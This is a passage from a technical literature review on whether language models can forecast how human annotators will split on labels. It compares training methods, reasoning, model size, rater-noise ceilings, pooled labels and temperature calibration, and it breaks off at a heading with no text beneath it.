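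## Comparisons of training methods, reasoning and model size

Models misjudge how much raters disagree even when a prompt asks directly for the share of raters giving each answer, and one suspected cause is training. Chat models learn to give answers that people prefer, and reasoning models learn from tasks with one correct answer. Either kind of training might teach a model to overlook legitimate disagreement. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) makes a broad version of this argument but reports no measurements. It describes models settling on a single meaning for contested terms such as "hate speech" and attributes this partly to training.

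Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, point to a standard theoretical account of how this could happen. Reinforcement learning usually rewards good answers while penalizing the model for moving too far from its starting behaviour. The ideal result gives each answer *y* a probability

q(*y*) ∝ p(*y*) × exp(r(*y*)/β),

where p is the starting probability, r is the reward, and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model starts at 60% for one label and 40% for another, and its reward is the chance of matching a random rater, 0.6 or 0.4. With β = 0.05, training multiplies the odds of the first label by e⁴, or about 55, and its probability rises to 99%.

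But Wagner and Abend's argument implies that a model trained this way could still state the shares correctly. The hypothesis can explain inaccurate stated shares only if the tendency to pick one answer carries over to questions about how others will answer.

### Reward models and split preferences

The first evidence came from reward models, which score answers during RLHF. The usual kind, called Bradley–Terry, gives each answer a number and predicts that a rater will prefer answer A to answer B with probability

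P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

The gap between a reward model's scores for two responses should be about 0.4 if 60% of raters prefer response A, and about 2.2 if 90% do. A good reward model would therefore give similar scores to two responses that divide raters.

*Diverging Preferences*, first released by Zhang and colleagues in 2024, examined why raters disagree about which of two answers is better. Raters disagreed on 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. The paper sorted the causes into ten categories, including length, errors, formatting (20% of disagreements in one dataset and 32% in the other), requests with more than one reasonable reading (20% and 22%), and taste in creative writing (14% and 22%). In one example, a user asked a chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer was a prose introduction in the role of the server, and the other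 imitated the server's command prompt.

The reward models' scores for two answers differed almost as much when raters strongly disagreed as when they agreed. One type, trained on majority labels, predicted ratings on a five-point scale. Its scores differed by an average of 1.57 points when raters agreed on the winner, 1.34 when they strongly preferred opposite answers, and 0.86 when most called the pair a tie. Using small score differences to find the divisive pairs gave an AUC of 0.40 to 0.49, slightly worse than guessing.

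Majority labels were only part of the problem. When Zhang and colleagues trained the same kinds of model on every rater's label, the AUC still stayed below 0.5. It rose to between 0.58 and 0.65 only when they changed the models to predict a spread of ratings for each answer.

In one dataset, a model rater given a widely used prompt for comparing chatbots named a winner on 76% of the most divisive pairs of answers and 73% of the pairs where people agreed. This is weaker evidence, because the prompt asked which answer was better, not how people's preferences would split.

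*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes a later reward model that can predict several separate clusters of ratings for one answer, and does so more often for answers that divided people. To study why preferences split, *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked 21 model raters to compare answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity and detail. Even when two models chose different winners, they agreed on 86% of the attribute comparisons. On 21 contested cases, seven people agreed 93% of the time about attributes but only 58% about the winner.

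Raters may therefore see much the same differences between two answers but weigh them differently, which fits the large role of length and formatting in Zhang and colleagues' data. To predict the split, a model would need to know how many raters care more about detail than brevity, which it could not learn by reading the answers more closely. The pattern is weaker for factual matters, as models that chose different winners agreed only 64% of the time about which answer was more accurate.

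### Ni and colleagues' 50 comparisons

Ni and colleagues tested the hypothesis directly on forecasts. They compared each reasoning model, which they classed as RLVR, with its RLHF counterpart. The comparison covered 50 settings, combining five model sizes, five datasets, and prompts with or without worked examples.

| Measure | Settings in which the RLVR model did better |
|---|---|
| Variance correlation, random samples | 40% |
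| Distribution error, random samples | 62% |
| Majority label (F1), random samples | 36% |
| Distribution error, high-disagreement items | 18% |

The comparison sets a higher bar for the RLVR models than it appears to. Each RLHF model made two forecasts, one directly and one after writing out its reasoning. The individual scores reproduce these percentages only if the RLVR model had to beat the better of the two. If all three forecasts were equally good, the RLVR model would win about a third of the time. Against that baseline, 18% is poor, 40% is unremarkable, and 62% is good.

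The RLVR models came closer to the human shares on ordinary samples but did worse on disputed items. Both results would follow if these models forecast more lopsided splits. For example, an RLVR model might forecast that 10% of raters will choose a label, while the model it is compared with forecasts 30%. The RLVR model's forecast is closer if no rater chooses the label, but further off if 40% do.

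The RLVR models were about as useful as the RLHF models for finding disputed items, even though their forecasts were more lopsided. Without worked examples, the average variance correlation was 0.24 for the RLVR models, 0.24 for the RLHF models with chain of thought, and 0.22 for the RLHF models answering directly. The RLVR models were less useful for estimating how much people disagree about those items.

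### Is the training or the reasoning responsible?

Two further results count against the idea that the problem with RLVR models is the long reasoning they write before answering. Chain of thought reduced the RLHF models' distribution error in 70% of settings on high-disagreement items and 72% on random samples. Ni and colleagues also made the RLVR models reason for longer by replacing the marker that ends their reasoning with the word "Wait", which can improve answers in mathematics. On high-disagreement items, doing this once helped in 60% of settings and doing it twice helped in 57.5%, but neither result was statistically significant.

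Chain of thought did not hurt the RLHF models, and extra thinking did not hurt the RLVR models further. Ni and colleagues therefore suspect that RLVR training, rather than written reasoning itself, makes models overlook disagreement. They suggest that practice on problems with definite answers makes a model focus on the least debatable parts of a prompt.

But the study is a weak test of RLVR. All five reasoning models belong to DeepSeek's R1 series, and only the largest, R1 itself, went through RLVR. DeepSeek distilled the other four from R1 by training existing Qwen and Llama models to imitate its written answers. The smallest RLHF model, Tulu 3.1, did have a final stage of RLVR, unlike the reasoning model of similar size.

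Separating R1 from the distilled models changes the results. The table gives the average distribution error on high-disagreement items, calculated from Ni and colleagues' individual scores.

| Pair | Worked examples | Chat model, direct | Chat model, chain of thought | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four distilled models and their partners | None | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Four distilled models and their partners | Five | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
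| DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 | None | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 | Five | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.24 |

The distilled models beat their partners' chain-of-thought forecasts in only 5 of 40 settings, while R1 beat V3's in 6 of 10. Most of the disadvantage therefore comes from the distilled models, which learned by imitation. The R1 and V3 results provide no evidence that RLVR is harmful, but ten settings with close scores can't show that it is harmless, especially since V3's training also included reasoning examples from an R1-series model, which may have made the two models more alike.

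Hu and colleagues' results also suggest that reasoning and RLVR matter little. Their benchmark, SimBench, combines 20 datasets of surveys, experiments and judgments, including ChaosNLI, and asks models to state the share of people who chose each option. A model scores 0 if it does no better than giving every option an equal share, and 100 if its predictions are perfect. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 40.8 without reasoning and 39.5 with it. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 27.8 with little reasoning and 29.0 with more. With chain of thought, GPT-4.1's score fell from 34.6 to 33.1 and DeepSeek-V3's rose from 32.9 to 33.2. R1 scored 34.5, slightly above V3. Hu and colleagues suggest that written reasoning is too rational to match people's quick judgments, which could explain why it helps so little.

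Following one model through each stage of training isolates the effect of training more cleanly. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) tracks OLMo-2-7B, a small open model, from its base version through imitation of good answers, training on preferences, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Further training brought the model closer to people's answers on the World Values Survey but moved it further away on two other surveys. The study suggests that the direction depends on whose opinions the training data resemble, in which case training has no single effect on forecasts.

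### What the models wrote

Ni and colleagues read the reasoning of R1 and V3 on 40 Gab posts to find out why the two models' forecasts differed. They chose posts for which the forecasts differed most, half from the high-disagreement set and half on which all the raters had agreed.

Both models had the same instructions, but on 34 posts (85% of the cases), R1 focused on the annotation guideline and assumed that everyone would apply it the same way, while V3 considered how people with different backgrounds might react. For example, one post accused technology companies of meeting secretly to steal an election and called the left desperate. R1 did not treat "the left" as a protected group, whereas V3 reasoned that people on the left might find the post offensive.

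The sample exaggerates the contrast because it leaves out posts on which the models gave similar forecasts. It also covers only one pair of models, and a model's written reasoning may not have determined its forecast. Ni and colleagues found a similar pattern in comments labelled for positive emotion, but gave no count.

V3 predicted more disagreement than R1 on 35 of the 40 posts. This makes its predictions more accurate only on disputed posts, and it did not always come from a better understanding of people. Ni and colleagues found that RLHF models reacted to capital letters and exclamation marks. No rater called a post reading "DEFEND EUROPA" hate speech, but an RLHF model predicted that 60% would, and its reasoning counterpart predicted 30%. The RLHF models could also miss hostility that used no ordinary swear words. For example, 75% of raters called a post that mocked Muslims with invented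 spellings hate speech, but the RLHF model predicted 30%, while the reasoning model predicted 70%.

With chain of thought, V3 had nearly the same error as R1 on high-disagreement items. So although V3's reasoning seems to give more weight to disagreement, it did not make V3's forecasts much better.

### Other model families and newer models

Several studies have compared base models with versions that had further training, and they cover many more model families than Ni and colleagues did. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) used records of about 208,000 people in psychology experiments to measure how much probability models gave to each person's actual response. In the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families, base models beat their further-trained versions in almost every comparison. The further-trained versions' average disadvantage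 was similarly small for chat models (0.11 standard deviations) and reasoning models (0.14).

The gap between chat and base models grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Binz and colleagues argue that overconfidence alone can't explain this gap, because a model that was only overconfident would still predict people's most common response as accurately as before, and the trained models did not. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) similarly reports that chat models in three families matched human response distributions worse than base models on every task. Models given a different kind of further training, designed to preserve variety, matched or beat the base models in 20 of 21 comparisons. The damage therefore seems to depend on what developers train a model to do.

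These studies measure the probabilities behind a model's answers, which can be a poor guide to the shares it would state. Hu and colleagues' comparison addresses the question more directly because their chat models stated shares, although their base models still supplied token probabilities. Across 13 pairs of base and chat models, further training raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agreed. The gain shrank steadily as people's answers became more spread out (correlation −0.94), and training lowered scores on the most divided questions.

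Much of that correlation could arise without any difference in insight, so it supports the hypothesis less strongly than it appears to. Evenly spread forecasts do well on questions that divide raters, whatever the model knows, as Stable Vicuna's did, and forecasts that favour one option do well on questions where raters agree. The base models' forecasts were probably more evenly spread, since the best base model scored only 16, not far above the score for equal shares. Overall, further training helped the larger models.

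Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the reasoning text from that of the model in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They tested seven open reasoning models on ChaosNLI and recorded each model's token probabilities before and after reasoning. In 19 of 21 cases, reasoning brought the probabilities closer to the shares of human raters who chose each label. Accuracy often did not improve in these cases, and on the MNLI items it fell for five of the seven models.

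They then gave each model the reasoning that other models had written. On the MNLI items, the choice of reasoning text accounted for 99% of the variation in accuracy, but only 9% of the variation in how far the model's probabilities were from the shares of human raters who chose each answer. The choice of model accounted for 83% of the latter. Reasoning seems to determine which answer the model ranks first, while the choice of model largely determines how much probability the other answers get.

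The distances need careful interpretation, however, because Chen and colleagues converted each model's raw scores into shares by dividing each score by the total. Scores of 22, 20 and 18 become 37%, 33% and 30%, whereas softmax, the usual conversion, would give 87%, 12% and 2%. Dividing by the total makes nearly every forecast close to even. Before reasoning, most of the models scored about as well as an equal-shares forecast on the same items, and reasoning improved on that only modestly. Chen and colleagues report that softmax gave consistent results. Xu and Jurgens reasonably call the evidence on reasoning mixed.

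Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) tested the most capable reasoning models in this literature in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*. They asked people and eight models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to rate from 0 to 100 how likely one event was given another, such as how likely it is that traffic was worse than usual if there was an accident on the highway. Between 25 and 30 people rated each of the 210 items, and each model rated each item 30 times.

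Gemini 3's ratings varied less than people's on every item, and the other models' ratings almost never varied as much as people's. Kamath and colleagues compared low and high reasoning effort on 30 of the items, and the typical rating never changed significantly. Yet in 90 of the 100 reasoning samples the researchers read, the models considered other things that might have happened.

Models tended to write longer reasoning on items that divided people. The rank correlation between reasoning length and disagreement was 0.50 for Gemini 3 and at least 0.30 for most of the other models. This may partly reflect how likely the events were, because people disagreed most about events of middling likelihood, which may take longer to reason about. But the correlation suggests that training towards single answers need not erase every sign of disagreement, even when the final ratings barely vary.

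No published study appears to have asked frontier reasoning models from 2026 to state how raters will split, then compared them with versions that lack the reasoning training. Kamath and colleagues asked models for their own ratings, and Inoshita and colleagues, who tested small models from 2026, used repeated answers. The direct evidence on RLVR only covers models up to the DeepSeek-R1 generation, from early 2025, so it is unknown whether current reasoning models have the same weakness.

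### Worked examples in the prompt

Ni and colleagues also tested whether a few examples would help. Their hate-speech prompt included five posts, each with the share of raters who had called it hate speech (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%). Across 75 settings, examples increased distribution error more often than they reduced it, but the effect depended heavily on the task.

| Task | Variance correlation improved | Distribution error improved, random samples | Distribution error improved, high-disagreement items |
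|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 80% | 80% | 53% |
| Positive emotion | 53% | 60% | 67% |
| Negative emotion | 53% | 53% | 53% |
| Chatbot preference | 27% | 0% | 0% |
| Ambiguous emotion | 13% | 13% | 13% |

On hate speech, examples reduced the RLVR models' average distribution error on random samples from 0.18 to 0.16 and raised their variance correlation from 0.37 to 0.42. On chatbot preference, examples increased the distribution error in all 15 settings, from about 0.25 to 0.28 on average.

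Ni and colleagues could not explain the difference. Hate-speech examples may show how raters apply a broad guideline, so a model that applies the ban on offensive language literally can learn how harsh a post must be before most people object. Preferences between chatbot answers depend on the question and on what raters value, so five examples reveal little about the next pair and may suggest patterns that don't exist. A team with some labelled items should test its prompt with and without examples before using it.

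### Model size

Larger models usually made better forecasts, but size helped more reliably with majority labels than with disagreement. Ni and colleagues correlated performance with the logarithm of parameter count in 30 settings. Larger models did better in 87% of settings at predicting the majority label and in 73% at ranking items by disagreement. On distribution error, they did better in 70% of settings for random samples but only 57% for high-disagreement items.

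On negative emotion, larger models were worse at ranking items by rater disagreement in all six combinations of reasoning method and prompt. Without worked examples or chain of thought, Qwen2.5 32B had a variance correlation of 0.44, while DeepSeek-V3, which is about 20 times larger, had 0.21. Among the reasoning models, the 14-billion-parameter model had 0.42 and R1 had 0.21.

Each of these correlations is based on only five models, which differ in more than size. The chat models come from several developers with different training methods. In the reasoning series, error on high-disagreement items fell with size on four of the five tasks, but the largest model is also the only one that isn't distilled, so either size or distillation could explain the difference in error.

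Hu and colleagues could better separate the effects of size and training method because they compared models within the same family, such as Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. Scores generally rose with the logarithm of size, so each doubling added a similar amount. Across eight models, SimBench scores correlated at 0.94 with scores on a test of broad knowledge and reasoning, but at only 0.48 with scores on a test of competition mathematics. Eight models is a small sample, but the difference suggests that larger models' knowledge of the world helps them forecast people's answers more than their mathematical skill does.

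## How much human disagreement can be predicted at all

Even a perfect model would mispredict some disagreement, because the votes depend partly on which raters happen to see each post. A post that divides the public evenly will sometimes go to three raters who agree, so the dataset records agreement. A post that nearly everyone finds harmless will sometimes go to one of the few people who object, and be recorded as disputed. Some of the apparent failure of prompted models may therefore come from this randomness in the labels.

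### Luck in small groups of raters

Let *p* be an item's true share, the proportion of the whole rater population that would choose a label. Ni and colleagues estimate it from the *n* raters who labelled the item, and assume that these raters represent the population. Even if they do, the observed share *p̂* varies with who happened to answer. The average of *p̂*² is *p*² + *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, so the average observed variance is

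E[*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)] = *p* − *p*² − *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* = *p*(1 − *p*)(*n* − 1)/*n*.

The measured variance therefore averages two-thirds of the true variance with three raters and 80% with five. A forecaster who predicts the true variance will seem to predict too much disagreement. Zhang and Çöltekin avoid this by dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n* when they compute the variance, which makes the average correct.

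That correction doesn't remove chance variation on individual items. Three raters either all agree, for a variance of 0, or split two to one, for a variance of 0.22. An item that divides people evenly will still get a unanimous vote from three raters a quarter of the time.

In a pilot study, Nie and colleagues collected 50 new labels for each of 100 items on which all five original raters had agreed. The average entropy of the new labels was 0.31 rather than zero, so the original five labels had missed some disagreement. The average was higher, at 0.80, for items on which only three of the five had agreed.

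### The score of a perfect forecaster

Suppose half the items in a dataset have a true share of 0.5 and half have a true share of 0.9. A forecaster who knows every true share predicts a variance of 0.25 for the first half and 0.09 for the second. Three raters then label each item.

| True share | Chance that all three agree | Chance of a two-to-one split | Average observed variance |
|---|---|---|---|
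| 0.5 | 25% | 75% | 0.167 |
| 0.9 | 73% | 27% | 0.060 |

When the two groups are the same size, the variance correlation is half the difference between the group averages, divided by the standard deviation of the observed variances across all items.

1. Half the gap is (0.167 − 0.060)/2 = 0.053.
2. Overall, 51% of items split. Each observed variance is either 0 or 0.222, so the standard deviation is 0.222 × √(0.51 × 0.49) = 0.111.
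3. The correlation is 0.053/0.111 = 0.48.

With five raters, half the gap is 0.064, the standard deviation is 0.100, and the correlation is 0.64. The forecaster's knowledge is the same in both cases. The next table extends the example to larger panels and adds the distribution error, which also stays above zero because of luck.

| Raters per item | Variance correlation of a perfect forecaster | Distribution error of a perfect forecaster |
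|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.89 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.03 |

These ceilings depend heavily on the mix of items and don't transfer to a real dataset. If half the items had a true share of 0.5 and the rest were unanimous, a perfect forecaster would reach 0.77 with three raters and 0.91 with five. If the true shares were 0.6 and 0.8, it would reach only 0.24 with three raters and 0.36 with five. If every item had the same true share, the ceiling would be zero, because the votes would vary only by chance.

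Ni and colleagues reported no ceiling, and the true shares in their data are unknown. Dividing the prompted models' average of 0.37 on hate speech by 0.64 therefore would not show that they achieved more than half of what was possible.

### Items chosen because raters split

When researchers use the votes to pick out disputed items, some of the items they select are divisive, and others are fairly clear but drew an unusual panel of raters by chance. A forecaster who knows what share of all raters would choose each label will predict a lopsided vote on the fairly clear items and be marked wrong.

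Suppose the two true shares are the same, but only 10% of items have a share of 0.5 and 90% have a share of 0.9. Five raters label each item, and a researcher keeps the items with three-to-two votes. Of the items kept, 54% have a true share of 0.9. The perfect forecaster's average error across all the kept items is 0.22, while always guessing 0.5 gives an error of only 0.10.

This weakens one of the worst results for prompted models, which nearly always did worse than a constant guess of 0.5 on Ni and colleagues' high-disagreement items. Their average errors of 0.19 to 0.29 are about what a forecaster with perfect knowledge gets in the example. The models' forecasts may still have been too lopsided, but this test can't measure by how much.

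Results on the Gab posts give some reason to think that human disagreement may be only partly predictable. Of the forecasters Ni and colleagues tested, a small trained model had the lowest distribution error on the random sample of posts (0.115), but its error on the high-disagreement posts was 0.256, worse than the prompted models' average.

Zhang and Çöltekin had a similar problem predicting a polarization score, which is 1 when half the raters choose the low end of a scale and half the high end. For items with observed scores near 1, their trained models predicted about 0.4. They suggest that a few unusual ratings can inflate the observed score, but they also mention that the training data had few high-scoring items and that raters differ in ways that aren't evident from the text.

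### Does the text show where people will disagree?

A forecaster also needs something to base a forecast on. Nakamura and colleagues tested whether simple features of a text are enough. Six features of their 1,400 political science texts went into a regression on how much the three authors had disagreed about the labels:

- the length of the text
- how rare its words are
- hedges and conditionals, such as "might" and "unless"
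- pronouns that could refer to more than one thing
- negations
- defects such as typos and incomplete sentences

Length was the only one of the six predictors with a statistically significant association with human disagreement, and raters disagreed more on longer texts. In a second regression, on disagreement among 13 models, none of the six was significant, although models also tended to disagree more on longer texts.

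Even the result for length is tentative. If none of the six features mattered, testing them all at the usual 5% threshold would still produce at least one significant result about a quarter of the time. With three raters, each text is recorded only as "agreed" or "split", and which one it gets depends partly on chance, so the tests could easily miss a modest effect of hedging or negation.

The regression is also a poor guide to how well a language model could predict disagreement. It counts words from fixed lists, and it compares texts only with others from the same study, so it ignores the large differences between tasks. Raters' average pairwise agreement was 99% when they looked for negative campaigning and 53% when they looked for emotive rhetoric.

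Nakamura and colleagues conjecture that disagreement depends on how a passage relates to the particular rule raters are applying. In the task on emotive rhetoric, raters had to decide whether the routine thanks and praise of parliamentary speech counted. In a task on climate change as a security issue, they had to decide whether a reference to a country's survival was enough. Counting hedges or rare words would not reveal either difficulty.

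Their experiment with clearer instructions supports this. Three people labelled American foreign policy documents from the Cold War, then relabelled them under more explicit rules. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Having seen the texts before may have helped, but crowd workers randomly assigned to the clearer instructions also disagreed less than those given the originals. A forecast of disagreement based only on the text would have been the same for both sets of instructions, so it would have been wrong for at least one of them.

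### Whose disagreement?

People in one group can also disagree about a text when people in another group, following the same rule, agree. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used SummEval, a collection of 1,600 machine-written news summaries. Three experts and five crowd workers had scored each summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Narayanan had Qwen2.5 32B score them too. Averaged over the four qualities, its scores correlated at 0.55 with the experts' scores and 0.04 with the crowd workers'.

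A better model would probably not have predicted the crowd's scores much better. The experts' average scores predicted the crowd's no better than the model did, with correlations between 0.01 and 0.07. Across six versions of the model, the largest 64 times the size of the smallest, the model's correlation with the experts' scores rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while its correlation with the crowd's never exceeded 0.06.

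The crowd workers were not answering at random either. One worker's scores correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four. Their scores depended partly on which article a summary came from but hardly at all on which system had written it, whereas the experts distinguished clearly between systems. Correcting for rater noise would not address the problem, because each panel is consistent with itself.

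The two panels also worked under different procedures. The experts scored everything twice, and the second time they could see one another's first scores. Their alpha rose from 0.41 in the first round to 0.71 in the second, according to figures Narayanan quotes from SummEval's creators. The crowd workers had a single anonymous round. The study therefore doesn't show whether expertise or procedure caused the gap, and it covers one dataset and one family of models.

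Narayanan studied scores rather than forecasts of disagreement, but the work also has a consequence for forecasting. Suppose three experts all rate a summary 5 and five crowd workers all rate it 2. Each panel is unanimous, but merging them produces a sharp split, so a forecast of "no disagreement" would be right for either panel and wrong for the merged data.

Nakamura and colleagues compared disagreement itself across groups, on a much smaller scale. They recruited two subject experts for one of their tasks and three for another. From each task, they used ten texts on which models agreed and ten on which models split. Agreement among the experts fell from 93% on the texts where models agreed to 60% where models split, and so did agreement among the three authors. Agreement among crowd workers was 60% where models agreed and 66% where they split. Across all 14 tasks, crowd workers did disagree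 more on texts that split the models, so this exception may not mean much. But in these two tasks, a good forecast of where experts would split would not have predicted where crowd workers would.

Ni and colleagues' prompts didn't say who the raters were. A model might therefore have correctly predicted how some other population would split, such as the people whose writing it learned from, and the benchmark would have counted this as an error.

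Naming the population also matters when the overall forecast looks right. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of two equal-sized groups, in which 80% of one group and 20% of the other choose option A. A model that swaps the two groups' percentages still predicts the overall 50/50 split perfectly, but its prediction for each group is wrong by 60 percentage points.

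### Pooled labels

Many datasets avoid disagreement by replacing individual ratings with their median or average. This pooled label can make a model rater look as good as human raters, or better. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) re-examined three benchmarks in which people and models had rated code or text about code.

In one study, six people rated how well programmers' messages explained the reason for a change. On the half of the messages that divided the raters most, GPT-4's agreement with the median rating was 0.63 on Krippendorff's alpha, while the raters' agreement with one another was 0.40. The comparison favors GPT-4, because a median smooths out individual quirks and is therefore easier to agree with than a single person is.

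He and colleagues therefore compared each person with the median of the other five. The human figure rose to 0.57, and GPT-4's remaining lead was no longer statistically significant. Averaging alone could account for this rise. If every rating were a message's true quality plus independent noise, raters who correlate at 0.40 with each other would correlate at about 0.55 with the average of five others. Compared with individual raters, without pooling, GPT-4 kept a small but significant lead of 0.07.

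Choosing items by disagreement makes the model look better in a second way. On code summaries that all three raters had scored differently, agreement among the raters was close to zero, as expected from this selection, while GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the median was 0.43 higher than the human baseline. He and colleagues then put one of the human raters in the model's place and selected summaries on which the other two disagreed. That rater's lead was 0.48 on summaries of Java code and 0.39 on Python, compared with 0.26 and 0.30 for GPT-4-turbo on the same summaries.

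Across all items, people did better than the original model rater on every quality rated, though the difference on code readability could be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not consistently do better than the original model. High agreement with a pooled label on disputed items is therefore weak evidence that a model judges them better than a person would, and no evidence that it can identify them as disputed.

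Pooling also destroys the data needed to measure disagreement, and so does milder filtering. Narayanan reports that HelpSteer2, the source of Ni and colleagues' chatbot comparisons, is normally released with only the three most similar of up to five ratings. Measuring disagreement from that release would underestimate it. Ni and colleagues required at least four ratings, so they presumably used a fuller version.

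### Why noise cannot explain everything

Other forecasters do better on the same votes, which is the best reply to the argument from noise. Models trained on rater labels predict disagreement much better than chance on several datasets. Apart from chance variation in the sample, no forecaster can beat the ceiling set by noise, so the ceiling must be at least as high as a trained model's score. On the Gab posts, the best trained model had a variance correlation of 0.55. The prompted models averaged 0.37, at most about two-thirds of what was possible.

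Differences between prompted models support the same conclusion. On negative emotion, Qwen2.5 32B did about twice as well as DeepSeek-V3 without written reasoning. Both were scored on the same items and votes, so noise in the labels can't explain the gap.

This reply is weaker for comparisons of chatbot answers, where the trained models' correlations were almost zero and the best prompted model reached 0.23. The ceiling there could be close to 0.23 or far above it, so the low scores may mean that little about the split can be predicted from the text, or that the models miss what divides people.

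Noise may also explain part of the difference between datasets. Zhang and Çöltekin's trained models did best on the dataset with about 11 raters per item and worse on the two with four or five. But the three datasets also differ in their texts and rating scales, so this is only a hint.

### What a fair test needs

A fair test needs many more raters per item than most datasets have. *SCRIBE* (2026), which collected ratings of meaning, estimates that an average rating would need about 14 raters per item to reach a reliability of 0.90 when people judged the items out of context, and 25 to 29 in context. For predicting how safe a place looks in an image, *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) puts the highest possible correlation with the average rating at 0.37 with one rating per image, 0.78 with ten and 0.87 with twenty.

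Both estimates are for average ratings, and disagreement can be harder to measure. In the worked example with five raters, a perfect forecaster's predictions would correlate at 0.74 with the observed shares but only 0.64 with the observed variances.

The test should also report its noise ceiling. A common method is to split each item's raters into two random halves and correlate the halves' results across items. The Spearman–Brown formula, 2*r*/(1 + *r*), converts that correlation into a reliability for the full panel, and the square root of that reliability is the ceiling. Researchers could do this with variances instead of averages, as long as each half has at least two raters. In the worked example with ten raters, the halves would have a correlation of 0.41, which gives an estimated ceiling of 0.76. This is slightly below the true ceiling of 0.80 but close enough to be useful.

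*Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) shows that agreement between two people usually understates the ceiling on how well a model can predict ratings, because both people's scores contain noise. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) instead reports how well a typical rater matches the others and how well an ideal model could do. A model can do better than the typical rater and still fall far short of the ideal model.

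Careless answers make it harder to calculate how much disagreement can be predicted. If everyone considers a post harmless but each of five raters clicks the wrong button 5% of the time, about 23% of such posts will show some dissent. Only about 2% will have two or more dissenters, which supports Ni and colleagues' decision to require at least two for their high-disagreement set. Adding raters doesn't remove this error, because the share of "hateful" votes settles at 5% instead of zero. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) tries to separate mistakes from real ambiguity with a statistical model of each rater. It finds that the ceiling depends substantially on the choice of estimator, so a range represents it better than a single figure.

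The prompt and the published results should state who the raters were, what instructions they had, and whether they saw one another's answers. ChaosNLI, with a hundred labels per item, has enough raters to check whether different groups split on different items, but nobody can do so because it publishes only the label counts, without identifying the raters.

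## Calibrating a model's ratings without retraining it

A project that has labels from several raters on some of its items can use them to correct a model's forecasts for the rest. Calibration does this by applying a formula to the model's probabilities, without changing the model itself. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) recommends this kind of correction for models that users can reach only through a company's interface and often can't fine-tune. Inoshita and colleagues found that light calibration brought models' emotion labels closer to the human distributions. But calibration can make forecasts match human ratings much better on average without making them any better at identifying disputed items.

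### Temperature scaling

Before a model answers, it gives every possible label a score, called a logit. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by the same number, *T*, before turning them into probabilities:

*pₖ* = exp(*zₖ*/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*/*T*),

where *zₖ* is the logit for label *k*. This is the same temperature that controls how varied a model's sampled answers are, but here a researcher picks the value that best fits a set of human labels. Values above 1 make the forecast more even.

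With two labels, only the gap between the logits matters. The table shows two posts for which the gaps are 4 and 2.

| | Share at *T* = 1 | Variance at *T* = 1 | Share at *T* = 2 | Variance at *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A (gap of 4) | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.881 | 0.105 |
| Post B (gap of 2) | 0.881 | 0.105 | 0.731 | 0.197 |

The higher temperature predicts much more disagreement, but post B is the more disputed post at both temperatures and would be at any other. Dividing by *T* shrinks every gap by the same factor, so the item with the smallest gap always has the highest predicted variance. A project that sends the 200 most disputed of its 1,000 posts to extra raters would choose the same 200 before and after. (The variance correlation can change a little, because the variances don't all grow in proportion.)

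With three or more labels, changing the temperature can change how items rank by entropy. Suppose a model's forecasts, in rounded percentages, are 73/27/0 for one item and 91/4.5/4.5 for another. At a temperature of 3, they become roughly 57/41/2 and 58/21/21, and the second item now has the higher entropy. But a single temperature fitted to a whole dataset contains no information about either item, so there is no particular reason to expect the new ranking to be better.

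Temperature scaling therefore finds disputed items about as well as the probabilities it starts from, and those can be poor. In *Predicting Disagreement with Human Raters in LLM-as-a-Judge Difficulty Assessment*, Ehara (2026) had two large open models rate the difficulty of 10,004 English sentences. The probability a model gave its chosen rating was a weak predictor of whether a human expert would choose a different one (AUC 0.54 to 0.57). This measures disagreement between a model and a person, not among people. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports a more favourable result. In all six comparisons, token probabilities were closer to human vote shares than the model's top label alone. But a forecast that spreads probability over several labels will usually beat one that puts it all on a single label, even if the spread is in the wrong places.

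The best temperature also depends on the labels used to fit it. Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, fitted temperatures for three small language models first to majority labels and then to the share of raters who chose each label. On ChaosNLI, fitting to the shares gave temperatures 2.2 to 3.5 times as high. A majority label records only which answer won, so if a model always picks that answer, fitting to majority labels does not lower its confidence on a 60/40 item. For one model, fitting to the shares cut the squared error from 0.302 to 0.169.

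Some of that gap may come from a difference in the items. Dogah seems to have fitted the first temperature on ordinary items and the second on items from ChaosNLI, which Nie and colleagues chose because raters disagreed about them. A temperature fitted on ordinary items would be too low for the ChaosNLI items even if it were fitted to shares.

### Dirichlet calibration and two alternatives

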